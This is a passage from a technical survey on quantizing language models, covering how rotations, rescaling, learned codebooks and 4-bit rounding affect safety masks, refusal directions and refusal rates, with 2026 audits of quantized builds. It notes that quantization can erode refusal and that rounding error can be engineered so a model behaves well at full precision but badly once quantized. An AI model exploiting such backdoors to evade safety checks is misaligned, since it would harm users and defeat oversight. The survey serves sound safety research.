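A rewriting that requires extra operations at run time is also exact only if the program running the model performs them. Prejzner (2026), in *Bielik-Q2-Sharp*, applied SpinQuant to an 11-billion-parameter Polish model. The rotated model wrote perfect Polish at full precision, but the 2-bit version wrote incoherent text. Prejzner attributes this to the lack of a public inference program that supports the run-time rotations. That explanation is doubtful, since the full-precision copy worked without them and SpinQuant has a variant that needs none. Rounding to 2 bits may have been enough to cause the failure. When Huang and Tsai rounded the rotated weights of Llama-2-7B to 2 bits, with the same rounding algorithm and a standard grid, and its activations to 4 bits, perplexity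 rose from 5.5 to 53.8.

### What rescaling does to the scores

Suppose a tool divides input channel j of a matrix W by a positive number s. To compensate, it multiplies column j of W by s:

W′ᵢⱼ = s × Wᵢⱼ

By the chain rule, the gradient changes the other way:

∂L/∂W′ᵢⱼ = (1/s) × ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ

When a rescaling multiplies a weight by s and divides its input by s, the weight's gradient also shrinks by a factor of s. The SNIP score multiplies the weight by its gradient, and the Wanda score multiplies the weight's size by the length of its input, so s cancels in both. The weight's magnitude grows by a factor of s, and its squared gradient shrinks by a factor of s².

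If the smaller input comes from another matrix, as the down matrix's input comes from the up matrix, the tool has divided a row of that earlier matrix by s. Wanda behaves differently on the earlier matrix because that matrix's inputs haven't changed.

| Score | Column multiplied by s | Matching earlier row divided by s |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | × s | ÷ s |
| SNIP | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Wanda | Unchanged | ÷ s for the whole row |
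| Squared gradient | ÷ s² | × s² |

The change in Wanda scores doesn't affect the ranking of weights within each row, which Wei and colleagues used for their safety masks, because every score in the row falls by the same factor. It could change a ranking over the whole matrix. Expected Safety Impact, the score that uses a standard deviation in place of the weight, stays the same only if the tool rescales every weight used to compute that standard deviation by the same factor.

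Weight d in the earlier invented example had a value of 0.1, an input length of 5 and a gradient of 0.9. Taking s = 10 changes these to 1, 0.5 and 0.09 without changing what the model computes. The weight's SNIP score is still 0.09 and its Wanda score is still 0.5, but its squared gradient falls from 0.81, the highest of the four weights, to 0.0081, the lowest.

Kim proves a general version of this for larger components, such as attention heads. If each component can be rescaled independently and has nonzero gradients, some choice of scales produces any desired ranking of the components by gradient size without changing the model's function. In 66 tests on attention layers of small text classifiers, rescaling typically replaced two of the three heads with the largest gradients. In the most extreme case, removing the 22 heads with the smallest gradients from a sentiment classifier left it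 with 50.92% accuracy, about chance. After a rescaling that changed none of the full model's predictions, four of the 22 heads selected for removal were different, and removing the new set left 94.84% accuracy.

Kim deliberately made many of these rescalings larger than those that training produces. In eight public models, equalizing the sizes of paired matrices required factors of only 0.837 to 1.077. Mild rescaling still changed which heads the ranking selected, and on one paraphrase task it changed accuracy after pruning by 17.89 points. None of the tests involved safety, but a mask based on squared gradients has the same weakness.

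Scores can avoid this problem by multiplying quantities whose changes under rescaling cancel out. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) shows that rescaling can produce any order when neurons are ranked by the variance of their activations, but that the ranking is stable if this variance is multiplied by the squared length of the outgoing weights. Li and Kim's score for safety units has this form, so rescaling a hidden neuron shouldn't change which units it selects.

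This concern is older than language models. Researchers once took a trained network's sharpness, meaning how steeply its loss rises when the weights change, as a sign of how well it would handle new data. Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that rescaling changes sharpness without changing the network's function, and therefore its performance on new data. In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) generalizes from such cases that a measurement of what a model computes should give the same value for every exact rewriting of the model.

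### Where a rotated weight goes

No score for an individual weight passes that test under rotation, because rotation spreads the weight over several positions. For example, a mask might protect the 10 in a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (10, 0) and (0, 2). Rotating the input by 45 degrees changes the rows to (7.07, 7.07) and (−1.41, 1.41). The new matrix gives the same output for the rotated input as the original did for the original input.

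A weight's energy can be measured by its square. Rotating a matrix on either side leaves the sum of its squared entries unchanged, a fact *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) uses, so the total energy here stays the same. But the protected position now holds only 50 of the original 100 units, and the other 50 have moved to the unprotected position beside it.

Suppose the tool keeps the protected 7.07 exact and rounds everything else to a multiple of 3. The top row becomes (7.07, 6). Rotating it back to the original coordinates gives (9.24, −0.76). Rounding did not change the value in the protected position, but the weight the mask was meant to protect has dropped from 10 to 9.24.

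Multiplying a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by Hadamard matrices on both sides spreads each weight across all 16.8 million positions. Each multiplication scales the weight's contribution by 1/64, so a weight w adds or subtracts w/4,096 at each position. If w is 1 and ordinary weights are around 0.02, it changes each entry by only about 0.00024. A mask that covers 1% of the positions now holds 1% of the energy of every original weight, whether or not it used to protect that weight, so it protects the original weights no better than a random mask of the same size.

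QuaRot rotates the attention output matrix and the down matrix on both sides. It rotates the gate, up, query and key matrices only on the input side, so each weight spreads over the 4,096 entries of its own row, at 1/64 of its size. Each row still belongs to the same neuron or attention head, so a mask that lists whole MLP neurons or heads still identifies the right rows in these matrices. A mask of individual weights no longer identifies the right entries. In the down matrix, the run-time rotation also mixes the neurons' columns.

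Rotation also changes the scores that a repeated search would produce. Wanda depends on the length of each input channel, and Karasan's analysis shows how unstable such per-coordinate quantities are. Some rotation always makes all the channels equally long, and in those coordinates Wanda ranks weights by size alone. Karasan tested a different measurement, which compares activations with shuffled copies of themselves to decide whether a passage contains the evidence for an answer. Across five language models, function-preserving changes of coordinates reversed a median of 26% of the decisions. Repeating the shuffle with a new random seed, without changing coordinates, reversed none of the 1,200 decisions checked.

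Rotating the input doesn't change the signed sum of each weight times its gradient across a row, because a dot product stays the same when both vectors rotate together. One can therefore still measure how much a neuron's incoming weights matter jointly, but not each weight's share of that total.

### Why a direction can follow a rotation

If R rotates the residual stream, every activation x becomes Rx. A direction v in the stream becomes Rv, and the projection of an activation onto it stays the same:

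(Rv)ᵀ(Rx) = vᵀRᵀRx = vᵀx

Papers that write activations as rows put the rotation on the other side, so the rotated direction is Rᵀv. Removing the refusal direction from a rotated model therefore has exactly the same effect as removing it from the original. This doesn't require knowing R, because recomputing the refusal direction on the rotated model gives the rotated version. The directions that Wei and colleagues found with ActSVD also rotate with the model.

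*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the standard terms, in which a quantity is invariant if a symmetry leaves it unchanged and equivariant if it changes by a known rule. Under rotation, projections are invariant and directions are equivariant. A mask is equivariant only when the rewriting sends each old coordinate to a single new one, so that its matrix has exactly one nonzero entry in each row and column. Reordering and rescaling meet this condition. A general rotation doesn't, because it turns position 7 into a mixture of thousands of positions, which a mask can't express as a list of positions.

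Inside attention heads, G needn't be a rotation and may stretch some coordinates more than others. Stretching changes angles, so it also changes which part of x lies along v. To remove the same part of the signal in the new coordinates, one has to transform the whole projection matrix Π into GΠG⁻¹. Recomputing the direction and removing it in the usual way would delete a different part.

| Rewriting | Mask of single weights | Direction |
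|---|---|---|
| Reorder neurons or heads | Follows if someone updates the list | Follows |
| Rescale matched channels | Positions hold, values change | Follows, but angles change |
| Rotate the residual stream | Lost | Follows exactly |
| Invertible change within a head | Lost | Follows only with its projection matrix |

A developer who has the rotation could undo it and find the protected weights again. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) makes the general point that after a change of parameters from θ to ψ = φ(θ), anyone who knows φ can recover every value of the loss by evaluating it at φ⁻¹(ψ). But a record of the rotation doesn't help the quantizer, because it rounds the rotated entries, each of which contains a little of every protected weight and of many others.

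One way around this is to separate the protected weights before rotating. This splits W into S + (W − S), where S holds the protected weights and zeros elsewhere, and only the second part is rotated and rounded. The program must either undo the rotation of the input before applying S, which takes extra computation, or store SRᵀ. Storing SRᵀ saves little memory because a single protected weight fills an entire row of it, so a mask with entries in every row would require a full 16-bit matrix.

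### Two factors, many versions

Low-rank factorization adds a further kind of freedom. If a product BA replaces a weight matrix, or a LoRA update takes that form, then for any invertible G

BA = (BG)(G⁻¹A)

The two pairs of factors give the same model, but a mask over the entries of B and A can select quite different parts of it depending on which pair is stored. Even the usefulness of a whole component, one column of B with the matching row of A, depends on the choice of G.

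Suppose B is the 2 × 2 identity matrix and A has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). Their product equals A, and deleting the second component changes it by 1, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the difference. Now let G have rows (1, 10) and (0, 1). B becomes G, and A becomes the matrix with rows (3, −10) and (0, 1). The product is unchanged, but deleting the second component now changes it by about 10.05, because that component contains a 10 that cancelled a −10 in the first. Kim proves that, over all choices of G, deleting a given component can change the product by any amount from the product's smallest nonzero singular value upwards.

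This freedom might explain the very low overlap of the Mistral LoRA masks, but that is still a conjecture. It can't be the whole explanation, because Llama and Qwen have the same freedom and their masks overlapped far more. Comparing the products BA from the ten training runs, instead of the separate factors, would test the conjecture directly.

Kim also constructs a score that no choice of G affects. It measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the whole product that keep its rank the same. It doesn't rank individual components, because the product alone doesn't determine them.

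### Are the trained coordinates arbitrary?

Masks may still be meaningful in the model where a researcher finds them. The symmetries determine which coordinates a model could use, but the coordinates that result from training aren't random. SiLU acts on one hidden neuron at a time, so the neurons of an MLP are real units of its computation, up to their order and scale. The usual optimizers also favour particular axes. Adam, for example, adjusts each weight's step according to that weight's own gradient history, so training the same model in rotated coordinates would take a different path.

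The measurements behind SpinQuant suggest that the residual stream has preferred axes, even though no elementwise function fixes them. In many layers of Llama-2-7B, Liu and colleagues measured activation kurtosis above 200, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. A random rotation brought it down to about 3. If the trained axes were like any others, rotation would have changed the kurtosis little. Kim's narrow range of balancing factors likewise suggests that training keeps the scales of paired matrices fairly close, although the symmetry would allow them to differ by a factor of thousands.

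The large effects that Wei and colleagues got from deleting selected weights are facts about the model, whatever its symmetries. But the same list of positions may not pick out the corresponding weights in a rewritten copy. Rotation-based tools deliberately change the trained coordinates to remove the outliers that make them distinctive.

A developer could build the mask after the rotation so that its positions are correct, but a small mask would probably protect less. The rotated weights closely follow a bell curve, where the largest 1% of values hold only about 8% of the total energy. Heavier-tailed weights can hold much more in their largest 1%. Safety scores may not even out as much as the weights do, because they also depend on inputs and gradients, but the rotation mixes those too. The developer would also have to know which rotation the quantizer will use. QuaRot randomizes the signs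 of its Hadamard matrix, so copies made with different random seeds would need different masks.

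## What does a learned codebook do to an individual weight?

A safety mask relies on each weight having its own stored value. Scalar quantization keeps a separate code for each weight, even if that code is only 2 bits long. Vector quantization stores one index for a group of weights, and many groups can share the same index. Changing or restoring one weight therefore usually affects the others in its group, and often weights elsewhere in the matrix.

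### Groups, codewords and Lloyd's algorithm

A vector quantizer usually cuts each row of a matrix into groups of d neighbouring weights. At b bits per weight, a group's index has d × b bits, so it can pick out one of

K = 2^(d×b)

codewords, or 65,536 for groups of eight at 2 bits per weight. Scalar quantization at 2 bits allows just as many combinations for eight weights, since 4⁸ is also 65,536, but those combinations have to form a regular grid. A codebook can place them wherever the groups of weights actually lie.

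The standard way to choose codewords is Lloyd's algorithm, better known as k-means clustering:

1. Start with K codewords, for example K groups picked at random from the matrix.
2. Assign every group to the codeword at the smallest squared distance.
3. Replace each codeword with the average of the groups assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

Neither step can increase the total squared error, so the procedure settles down, though not necessarily on the best codebook.

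Suppose d = 2 and the groups (1.0, 0.2), (1.2, 0.0) and (2.0, 0.4) share a codeword. Their average is (1.4, 0.2), so the 2.0 becomes 1.4. If that weight is safety-critical, its new value depends on two other groups that may have nothing to do with safety.

The codebook takes up space. A table of 65,536 codewords, each with eight 16-bit numbers, occupies 1 MiB, which adds half a bit per weight to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Prejzner found that codebooks, scales and other extras brought a 2-bit VPTQ version of the Polish model to about 3.58 bits per weight. Larger groups make an explicit table impossible. Van der Ouderaa, Croci and colleagues (2024), in *Pyramid Vector Quantization for LLMs*, calculate that a table for groups of 128 weights at 4 bits would need more than 10¹⁵⁴ bytes. Methods with large groups therefore use implicit codebooks, in which a formula computes each codeword from its index.

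### Weighting errors by the activations

Plain k-means counts every error equally, but an error matters more in a weight that usually multiplies a large input. If X holds the layer's inputs on calibration data and E is the rounding error, the layer's output changes by EX. The squared size of that change is the trace of E(XXᵀ)Eᵀ, so XXᵀ determines how much each error counts.

Van Baalen, Kuzmin and colleagues (2024), in *GPTVQ*, applied k-means to pairs of weights in Llama-2-7B, which originally had a perplexity of 5.47. At 3 bits per weight, perplexity rose to 8.23 with plain k-means, 6.95 with a version that used the inputs, and 6.03 with a good scalar method. At 2 bits, both versions of k-means ruined the model, with perplexities of about 1,300 and 948.

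Their own method, GPTVQ, measures the distance between a group x and a codeword c as

(x − c)ᵀH(x − c)

where H is a small matrix computed from the layer's inputs. The assignment step uses this distance, and the averaging step becomes a weighted average. GPTVQ then works through the matrix from left to right. Each time it rounds d columns, it shifts the remaining columns to compensate for the error it has just made. At the end it adjusts the codewords once more, leaving the assignments as they are.

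Because of the compensation, a protected weight may already have changed by the time GPTVQ reaches it. The weighting doesn't help much, because XXᵀ is the same for every row of the matrix. It can favour some inputs over others, but not a neuron that matters for refusal over the other neurons in the layer. Using refusals as calibration text would change X, but the weighting would still be the same for every row.

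### How small the average error can be

Information theory limits how well any of these methods can do. If the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance σ², no quantizer that uses R bits per weight can have a mean squared error below

D(R) = σ² × 2^(−2R)

At 2 bits this bound is σ²/16, or 0.0625σ². The best scalar quantizer has an error of 0.118σ², nearly twice the bound. *QTIP* (Tseng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) and *Leech Lattice Vector Quantization for Efficient LLM Compression* (van der Ouderaa, van Baalen and colleagues, 2026) report how much of the gap larger groups can close.

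| Quantizer at 2 bits per weight | Weights rounded together | Mean squared error, in units of σ² |
|---|---|---|
| Best scalar quantizer | 1 | 0.118 |
| E8 lattice codebook (QuIP#) | 8 | 0.089 |
| Leech lattice | 24 | 0.084 or 0.078, depending on the version |
| Trellis code (QTIP) | 256 | about 0.069 |
| Theoretical bound | Unlimited | 0.0625 |

A lattice is a regular arrangement of points in space, and E8 and the Leech lattice give the densest packings of equal spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Grouping weights helps even when they are unrelated. *QuIP#* (Tseng, Chee and colleagues, 2024) explains that rounding weights one at a time, called scalar quantization, produces combinations that fill a cube, while normally distributed weights form a ball. Many of the combinations therefore fall in corners of the cube where there are almost no weights.

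These figures describe ideal random numbers. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) points out that such codebooks are designed for normally distributed weights, but no theorem guarantees that the weights they receive follow that distribution. The figures also don't settle which method is best in practice. The trellis code has a lower error than the Leech code in the table, but when van der Ouderaa and colleagues ran both on Llama-2-7B without fine-tuning, the Leech version that quantizes each group's length separately from its direction reached a perplexity of 6.83, better than QTIP's 7.28. The other Leech version reached 7.61.

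### Why a good average can hide a lost weight

The bound and the measured errors are averages over all the weights. An average of 0.078σ² could mean that 1% of the weights are off by 2.8 standard deviations and the rest are exact. Real errors are spread more evenly, but the theory doesn't limit the error in a particular weight chosen in advance. Tseng and colleagues also prove a guarantee for QuIP#, but it bounds the expected error in a layer's whole output, not in each weight.

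The E8 lattice shows how an individual weight can lose out. Its points consist of eight integers or eight half-integers (such as 0.5 or −1.5), with an even sum. It has as many points per unit of volume as the grid of all integers, and a lower average error. Now take the group

(0.99, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

Rounding each weight to the nearest integer gives (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), which is almost exact. But those numbers add up to 1, which is odd, so this point isn't in E8. The nearest E8 point is all zeros, so the only sizeable weight in the group becomes zero.

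Rounding to the integer grid changes a single weight by at most 0.5. Rounding to E8 can change one by up to 1, even though the largest possible error for the whole group is smaller (1 instead of about 1.41). A practical codebook contains only part of the lattice, so groups outside that part can have larger errors.

### AQLM, QuIP#, QTIP and their successors

*Extreme Compression of Large Language Models via Additive Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues, 2024) introduced AQLM, which learns its codebooks from the model. AQLM represents each group of weights as a sum of codewords, one from each of M codebooks, multiplied by a scale for the row.

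1. Run k-means on the groups to get the first codebook. Subtract each group's codeword and run k-means on what is left to get the next.
2. Adjust the codewords by gradient descent so that the layer's outputs on calibration data change as little as possible.
3. Search for better combinations of indices, keeping several of the best candidates at each stage, and alternate with step 2 until the error stops falling.
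4. Once every matrix in a transformer block is done, freeze the indices and tune the codebooks, scales and normalization weights to reproduce the block's original output.

At about 2 bits per weight, Llama-2-7B reached a perplexity of 6.59, compared with 5.12 for the original. Tuning the codebooks in the last step contributed far more than tuning the normalization weights. This tuning adjusts each codeword based on the errors of every group that uses it, which also changes any protected weights in those groups. The calibration data came from RedPajama, a collection of general training text, so refusals presumably had little influence on the final codewords.

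QuIP# uses a fixed codebook. It multiplies each matrix by randomized Hadamard matrices on both sides, then rounds groups of eight entries to points based on the E8 lattice. The multiplication makes a mask of single weights point to the wrong entries even before rounding. Eight bits of the index select one of 256 patterns of absolute values, seven give signs (the eighth sign follows from the rule about even sums), and the last bit shifts the whole group up or down by a quarter. The table therefore needs only 1 KiB. In Tseng and colleagues' tests on a consumer graphics card, the 2-bit QuIP# copy of Llama-2-7B generated about 106 tokens per second, compared with 33 for the full-precision model. AQLM generated about 21, because its 1 MiB codebooks don't fit in the processor's fastest memory.

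QTIP stores a string of bits and computes each weight from a 16-bit window of it, instead of using a separate codeword for each small group of weights. The window moves by 2 bits for the next weight, so neighbouring weights share 14 bits, and flipping one stored bit can change eight consecutive weights. QTIP finds the best string for 256 weights with the Viterbi algorithm, which builds the string step by step and drops any partial string that can't be part of the best one. Some versions compute the weights with a few arithmetic operations instead of a lookup table.

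The 2026 Leech-lattice method rounds 24 weights at a time. The version Malandrino (2026) built for Qwen3-4B in *Unfolding the Leech Lattice* uses 47 bits to select one of about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ directions and one bit to select a length. For a mask, the method's most useful property may be that it can work without rotation. On Llama-2-7B, leaving out the rotation raised perplexity from 6.83 to 7.27 with the Leech method and from 7.96 to 106 with the E8 codebook. The Leech method's MMLU score still fell from 34.9% to 29.8%, where guessing would give 25%. *CurveTQ* (2026) proposes a trellis code that also works without rotation.

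*LC-QAT* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains the model while quantizing it. It computes every codeword for a matrix from one formula, c = Az + B, where z is a list of four integers from 0 to 3. A and B together contain 20 numbers, which define all 256 codewords. Changing one entry of B shifts one weight in every group of four, or a quarter of the stored matrix.

*E8-QAT* (Lei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the lattice fixed and trains a continuous copy of the weights, rounding it to the nearest E8 points at each step. Training can therefore move one group of weights to a new point without moving any other group. The paper's 2-bit version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B matched the full-precision model's average of 73.93% on four question-answering benchmarks, but scored lower on following instructions (83.0% against 85.4%).

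### One codeword, many groups

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains 2,097,152 groups of eight weights. With 65,536 codewords, each codeword represents 32 groups on average. If quantization damages one safety-critical weight and a developer corrects the matching number in the codeword, the correction also changes an average of 31 other weights in the same position in other groups. Replacing the whole codeword changes an average of 256 weights.

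The number of groups that share a codeword depends heavily on how a method arranges its codebooks. AQLM can also reach 2 bits by adding codewords from two codebooks of 256 entries, so each codeword contributes to 8,192 groups of the same matrix. For one comparison, Lei and colleagues shared a single AQLM codebook of 65,536 entries among all the MLP matrices in a layer. In a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, each codeword would then represent 336 groups. In QuIP#, each of the 256 stored patterns produces 256 codewords, and every matrix uses the same table, so editing a pattern would change weights throughout the model.

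A developer could instead keep the codebook and give the damaged group a different index. This affects only the eight weights in that group, but a codeword closer to the protected weight will usually fit the other seven less well, since otherwise the quantizer would probably have chosen it already.

With a very large codebook, few groups of weights share a codeword. Malandrino's copy of Qwen3-4B has about 151 million groups and far more available codewords, so most groups probably have a unique one. But each index determines 24 weights, so changing one weight means finding a new lattice point for all 24.

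### How many groups does a mask touch?

If a mask marks 3% of the weights at random, about 22% of groups of eight weights contain at least one marked weight (1 − 0.97⁸). This share rises quickly with group size.

| Weights per group | Groups touched by a random 3% mask | Groups touched if the marks fill whole groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 3% |
| 8 | 22% | 3% |
| 24 | 52% | 3% |
| 256 | Nearly all | 3% |

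Important weights tend to cluster. *SpQR* (Dettmers, Svirschevski and colleagues, 2023) mapped how much each weight in LLaMA-65B would affect its layer's output if it were rounded. The sensitive weights often lay along parts of rows, single columns, or stripes 128 weights wide that corresponded to particular attention heads.

How much clustering helps depends on its direction, because the groups run along the rows. Marks fill whole groups if they cover a row or a wide stripe of neighbouring columns, but not if they cover isolated columns. If 3% of the columns are marked at random, 22% of the groups contain a marked weight, the same as if the marks were scattered.

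Some safety masks may cluster along columns, which is the unhelpful direction. Wei and colleagues pick the highest-scoring weights within each row, which prevents their masks from concentrating in a few rows, and their Wanda scores favour columns with large inputs. Dettmers and colleagues measured sensitivity to rounding, not safety, so clustering in real safety masks has to be counted separately. Researchers could easily do this with the masks they already have.

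### Keeping the marked weights out of the codebook

The most direct solution is a sparse overlay, the same split that can keep protected weights out of a rotation. It stores the exempt weights, S, at 16 bits with their positions in the original matrix, and the quantizer rounds only the rest, D. The program multiplies the input X by D and S separately and adds the results. SpQR exempts about 1% of the weights and rounds the rest to 3 or 4 bits. *SqueezeLLM* (Kim, Hooper and colleagues, 2023) exempts 0.45%, a mix of extreme values and weights to which the loss is sensitive. At 3 bits, this lowered the perplexity of LLaMA-7B from 7.75 to 7.58.

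Both systems use scalar quantization for D, but the same split would work with a codebook. The quantizer could ignore the exempt positions when it picks a codeword, which would leave it freer to fit the other weights in the group.

An overlay stores both a position and a value for each exempted weight. If each takes 16 bits, exempting 3% of the weights adds an average of about 0.96 bits per weight across the model, which brings a 2-bit model to almost 3 bits. The smallest mask Al Hakim and colleagues used, which covered 20% of the weights, would add 6.4 bits per weight.

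Storing a weight in high precision also doesn't guarantee that it keeps its original value. SpQR chooses which weights to exempt from rounding, then rounds the others and adjusts the exempt ones to compensate for the remaining error. This is sensible if the aim is to preserve the layer's output, but a developer who wants to keep the protected values exactly would have to switch that adjustment off and accept a somewhat larger error elsewhere.

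The effect on speed depends on the software implementation. *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025) notes that SpQR's specialized routine for the overlay is faster than the standard one, and Dettmers and colleagues report that the complete system generates text 20–30% faster than a 16-bit model. But Tseng and colleagues found that QuIP# was more than 40% faster than SpQR and SqueezeLLM at the same or better quality, and they say that scattered high-precision weights are slow to multiply.

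Malandrino measured more directly how an overlay affects speed. His Leech-lattice files take 2.07 bits per weight on disk, but his program expands them to 4.80 bits in memory to decode them quickly. A more compact layout stores most groups in a shorter form and puts the exact records for the remaining 3.38% in a separate table, which acts as the overlay. With this layout, the program read about 10% less data but took 8% longer, because it had to read a second, irregular stream. The overlay restores exact codewords in rotated coordinates, not original weights, but an overlay for a safety mask would require the same irregular reads.

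Exempting whole groups avoids storing a position for every weight, but it takes a lot of storage when the marked weights are scattered. Keeping 22% of the groups at 16 bits in an otherwise 2-bit matrix adds about 3 bits per weight. E8-QAT already stores a list of exceptions for groups that training has moved outside the 65,536 standard points. Each exception takes 20 bytes, and there are so few that they add less than 0.1% to the index storage. Using the same format for 22% of the groups would add 4.3 bits per weight.

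Exempting whole rows from quantization takes much less storage than exempting individual weights, if the protected weights lie in a few rows. Keeping 3% of the rows at 16 bits adds only 0.42 bits per weight, and the program can read them as ordinary blocks of memory. An exempt row also survives a rotation of its inputs, because the tool can rotate the row without rounding it. This suits a method that identifies whole neurons, such as Li and Kim's. It doesn't help with a random 3% mask, which would mark about 123 weights in every row of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

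The remaining option is to change how the quantizer counts errors. SqueezeLLM clusters single weights (d = 1) and minimizes

Σ Fᵢ × (wᵢ − Q(wᵢ))²

where Q(wᵢ) is the rounded weight and Fᵢ is the average squared gradient of the loss. This pulls the codewords towards sensitive weights. At 3 bits, it gave LLaMA-7B a perplexity of 7.75, compared with 28.26 for evenly spaced values, though clustering without the weighting would have brought part of that gain. To favour safety, a developer could compute Fᵢ on refusals. Unlike GPTVQ's weighting, it can differ between rows.

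In the earlier example, giving the group (2.0, 0.4) eight times the importance of each of the other two moves the shared codeword from (1.4, 0.2) to (1.82, 0.34). The error in the weight 2.0 falls from 0.6 to 0.18. The errors in the first weights of the other groups rise from 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.82 and 0.62, unless those groups switch to another codeword in the next round.

This weighting needs no extra storage or time when the model runs, but it only makes a large error in a protected weight less likely. It has less effect with a fixed codebook such as E8, where it can influence which point a group gets but can't move the points. SqueezeLLM's formula is also based on the assumption that training has brought the gradient of the loss close to zero, so that only the squared error matters. That may not be true of a loss measured on refusals alone, since the model learned to refuse and to be helpful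 at the same time. If the gradient isn't zero, the loss depends on the direction in which a weight moves as well as the distance, and the formula leaves out direction.

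## Why does 4-bit rounding change refusal in some models and not in others?

Audits published in 2026 have produced conflicting results on whether scalar quantization weakens refusal. It should disturb refusal less than a shared codebook does, because it keeps a separate code for every weight.

### The audits of 2026

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 45 quantized builds of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Eleven were made with AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use calibration data, and the other 34 were GGUF files at 2 to 8 bits. AWQ rescales input channels before rounding, and GPTQ is the scalar method that GPTVQ extends.

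The audit looked for builds that would pass a quality check but still be unsafe, meaning that their text quality was no more than two points below the original's but they refused harmful requests at least ten points less often. Nine builds met both criteria, seven of them made with AWQ or GPTQ. The GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B refused 68 points less often, although its quality score rose. But the six builds in Q4_K_M, a 4-bit GGUF format, changed refusal by at most 2.7 points according to a judge model. The choice of measure matters, since the judge and a key-phrase test gave refusal rates 65 points apart for one of those six. A second judge relabelled 11,470 replies and agreed with the first on 90% of them, and all nine classifications stayed the same.

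Prasad and Pal (2026) reported a more reassuring result in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. Rounding to 4 bits lowered attack success or left it unchanged in seven of the nine chat models they tested. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model to begin with, where attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. They tested the models at 16 bits, 8 bits (GPTQ) and 4 bits (AWQ), and varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. Six judge models scored about 322,000 replies from 161 configurations. Raising the temperature made individual outcomes much less stable, but temperature and rounding together mostly did no more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

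Both audits tested AWQ at 4 bits, and Kadadekar classed three of five such builds as dangerous. The audits used different models, and neither compared rounding with an equally large change of another kind to the weights. They therefore can't show whether the damage came from something specific to rounding or from disturbing a fragile model.

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, studied 16 language models and looked at decision margins. A margin m is how strongly a model prefers one option to another, for instance its score for refusing minus its score for complying. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) gives their rule for the margin after quantization:

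m′ ≈ c × m + b

with c usually below one, so that quantization shrinks margins towards zero. Shrinkage alone can't change a decision, because multiplying m by a positive number leaves its sign the same. A decision flips only if the offset b or the scatter around the rule carries the margin across zero, and a shrunken margin makes that easier.

The rule doesn't hold for every model. *Sirius-Tiamat* fitted the same line to an encoder, a model that makes a decision in one pass without writing text. At 4 bits, c was 1.01 and b was −0.43; at 3 bits, c was 0.95 and b was −1.23. The main effect was a shift in one direction, with growing scatter and almost no shrinkage.

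These studies do agree that close decisions flip first. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) examines two models. The original version of one was less than 70% confident on 16.3% of the questions, and those questions accounted for 86% to 90% of the flips at 4 bits. This may explain why SmolLM3-3B did badly, since a model that only just refuses many requests can lose more refusals when it is rounded. It doesn't explain why some builds refuse more after rounding.

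### The first-order argument

A little calculus shows how errors of equal size can push refusal either way. Let m(W) be the refusal margin on some prompt, and let Gᵢⱼ be its gradient with respect to the weight Wᵢⱼ. For a small rounding error E,

m(W + E) ≈ m(W) + Σ Gᵢⱼ × Eᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over every rounded weight. This sum is the inner product of G and E, and it equals ‖G‖ × ‖E‖ × cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. The number of bits mostly determines ‖E‖. The sign of the change depends entirely on the angle.

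Suppose the margin's gradients with respect to three weights are 0.6, −0.4 and 0.2, and rounding changes the weights by 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1. The margin rises by 0.06 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.12. Reversing all three errors lowers it by 0.12. Changing the weights by 0.1, 0.1 and −0.1 instead leaves the margin unchanged, even though the error in each weight has the same size, 0.1, in all three cases.

If an error E is unrelated to the gradient G, its average effect is zero and its typical effect is ‖G‖ × ‖E‖/√n, where n is the number of weights. For 3 billion weights, √n is about 55,000, so a random error is almost at right angles to the gradient. A real rounding error that points even very slightly along or against the gradient can therefore have a larger effect than most random errors of the same size.

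Each prompt has its own gradient, so the same rounding error raises some margins and lowers others. If these changes are scattered around zero, individual decisions change in both directions and the overall refusal rate hardly changes. If most of them have the same sign, the rate shifts.

Compensation methods such as GPTQ usually treat this first-order term as negligible, as SqueezeLLM's formula does. *First-Order Error Matters*, by Qin, Li and colleagues, disputes that assumption. Training pushes the gradient of the training loss towards zero, but nothing pushes the gradient of a refusal margin towards zero, so it can be large.

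The simplest way to forecast flips from this argument is to treat E as random noise. If the noise moves margins by a typical amount σ, a decision with margin m flips with probability Φ(−|m|/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 16% for a margin of one σ and about 0.1% for three. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tests this formula on reward models, which score replies during training, and finds that it fits six of them well. For a Qwen2.5-3B model that acted as a judge, however, the formula predicted flips in 23.6% of comparisons, but 37.6% flipped. These included decisions with margins of three to five σ, which Gaussian noise would almost never flip.

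Refusals show the same discrepancy. *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization* (Razan and Shivam, 2026) compared how random weight noise and real 4-bit error affect the margin of the reply's first token. According to Kaya's summary, the refusals that were weakest at full precision were the ones that broke, but the noise model predicted too few flips. The first-order formula could still be right, because the assumption of patternless noise is what fails. Rounding error is a fixed function of the weights, and attackers can engineer it so that a model behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized.

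### Measuring a shift against an 8-bit build

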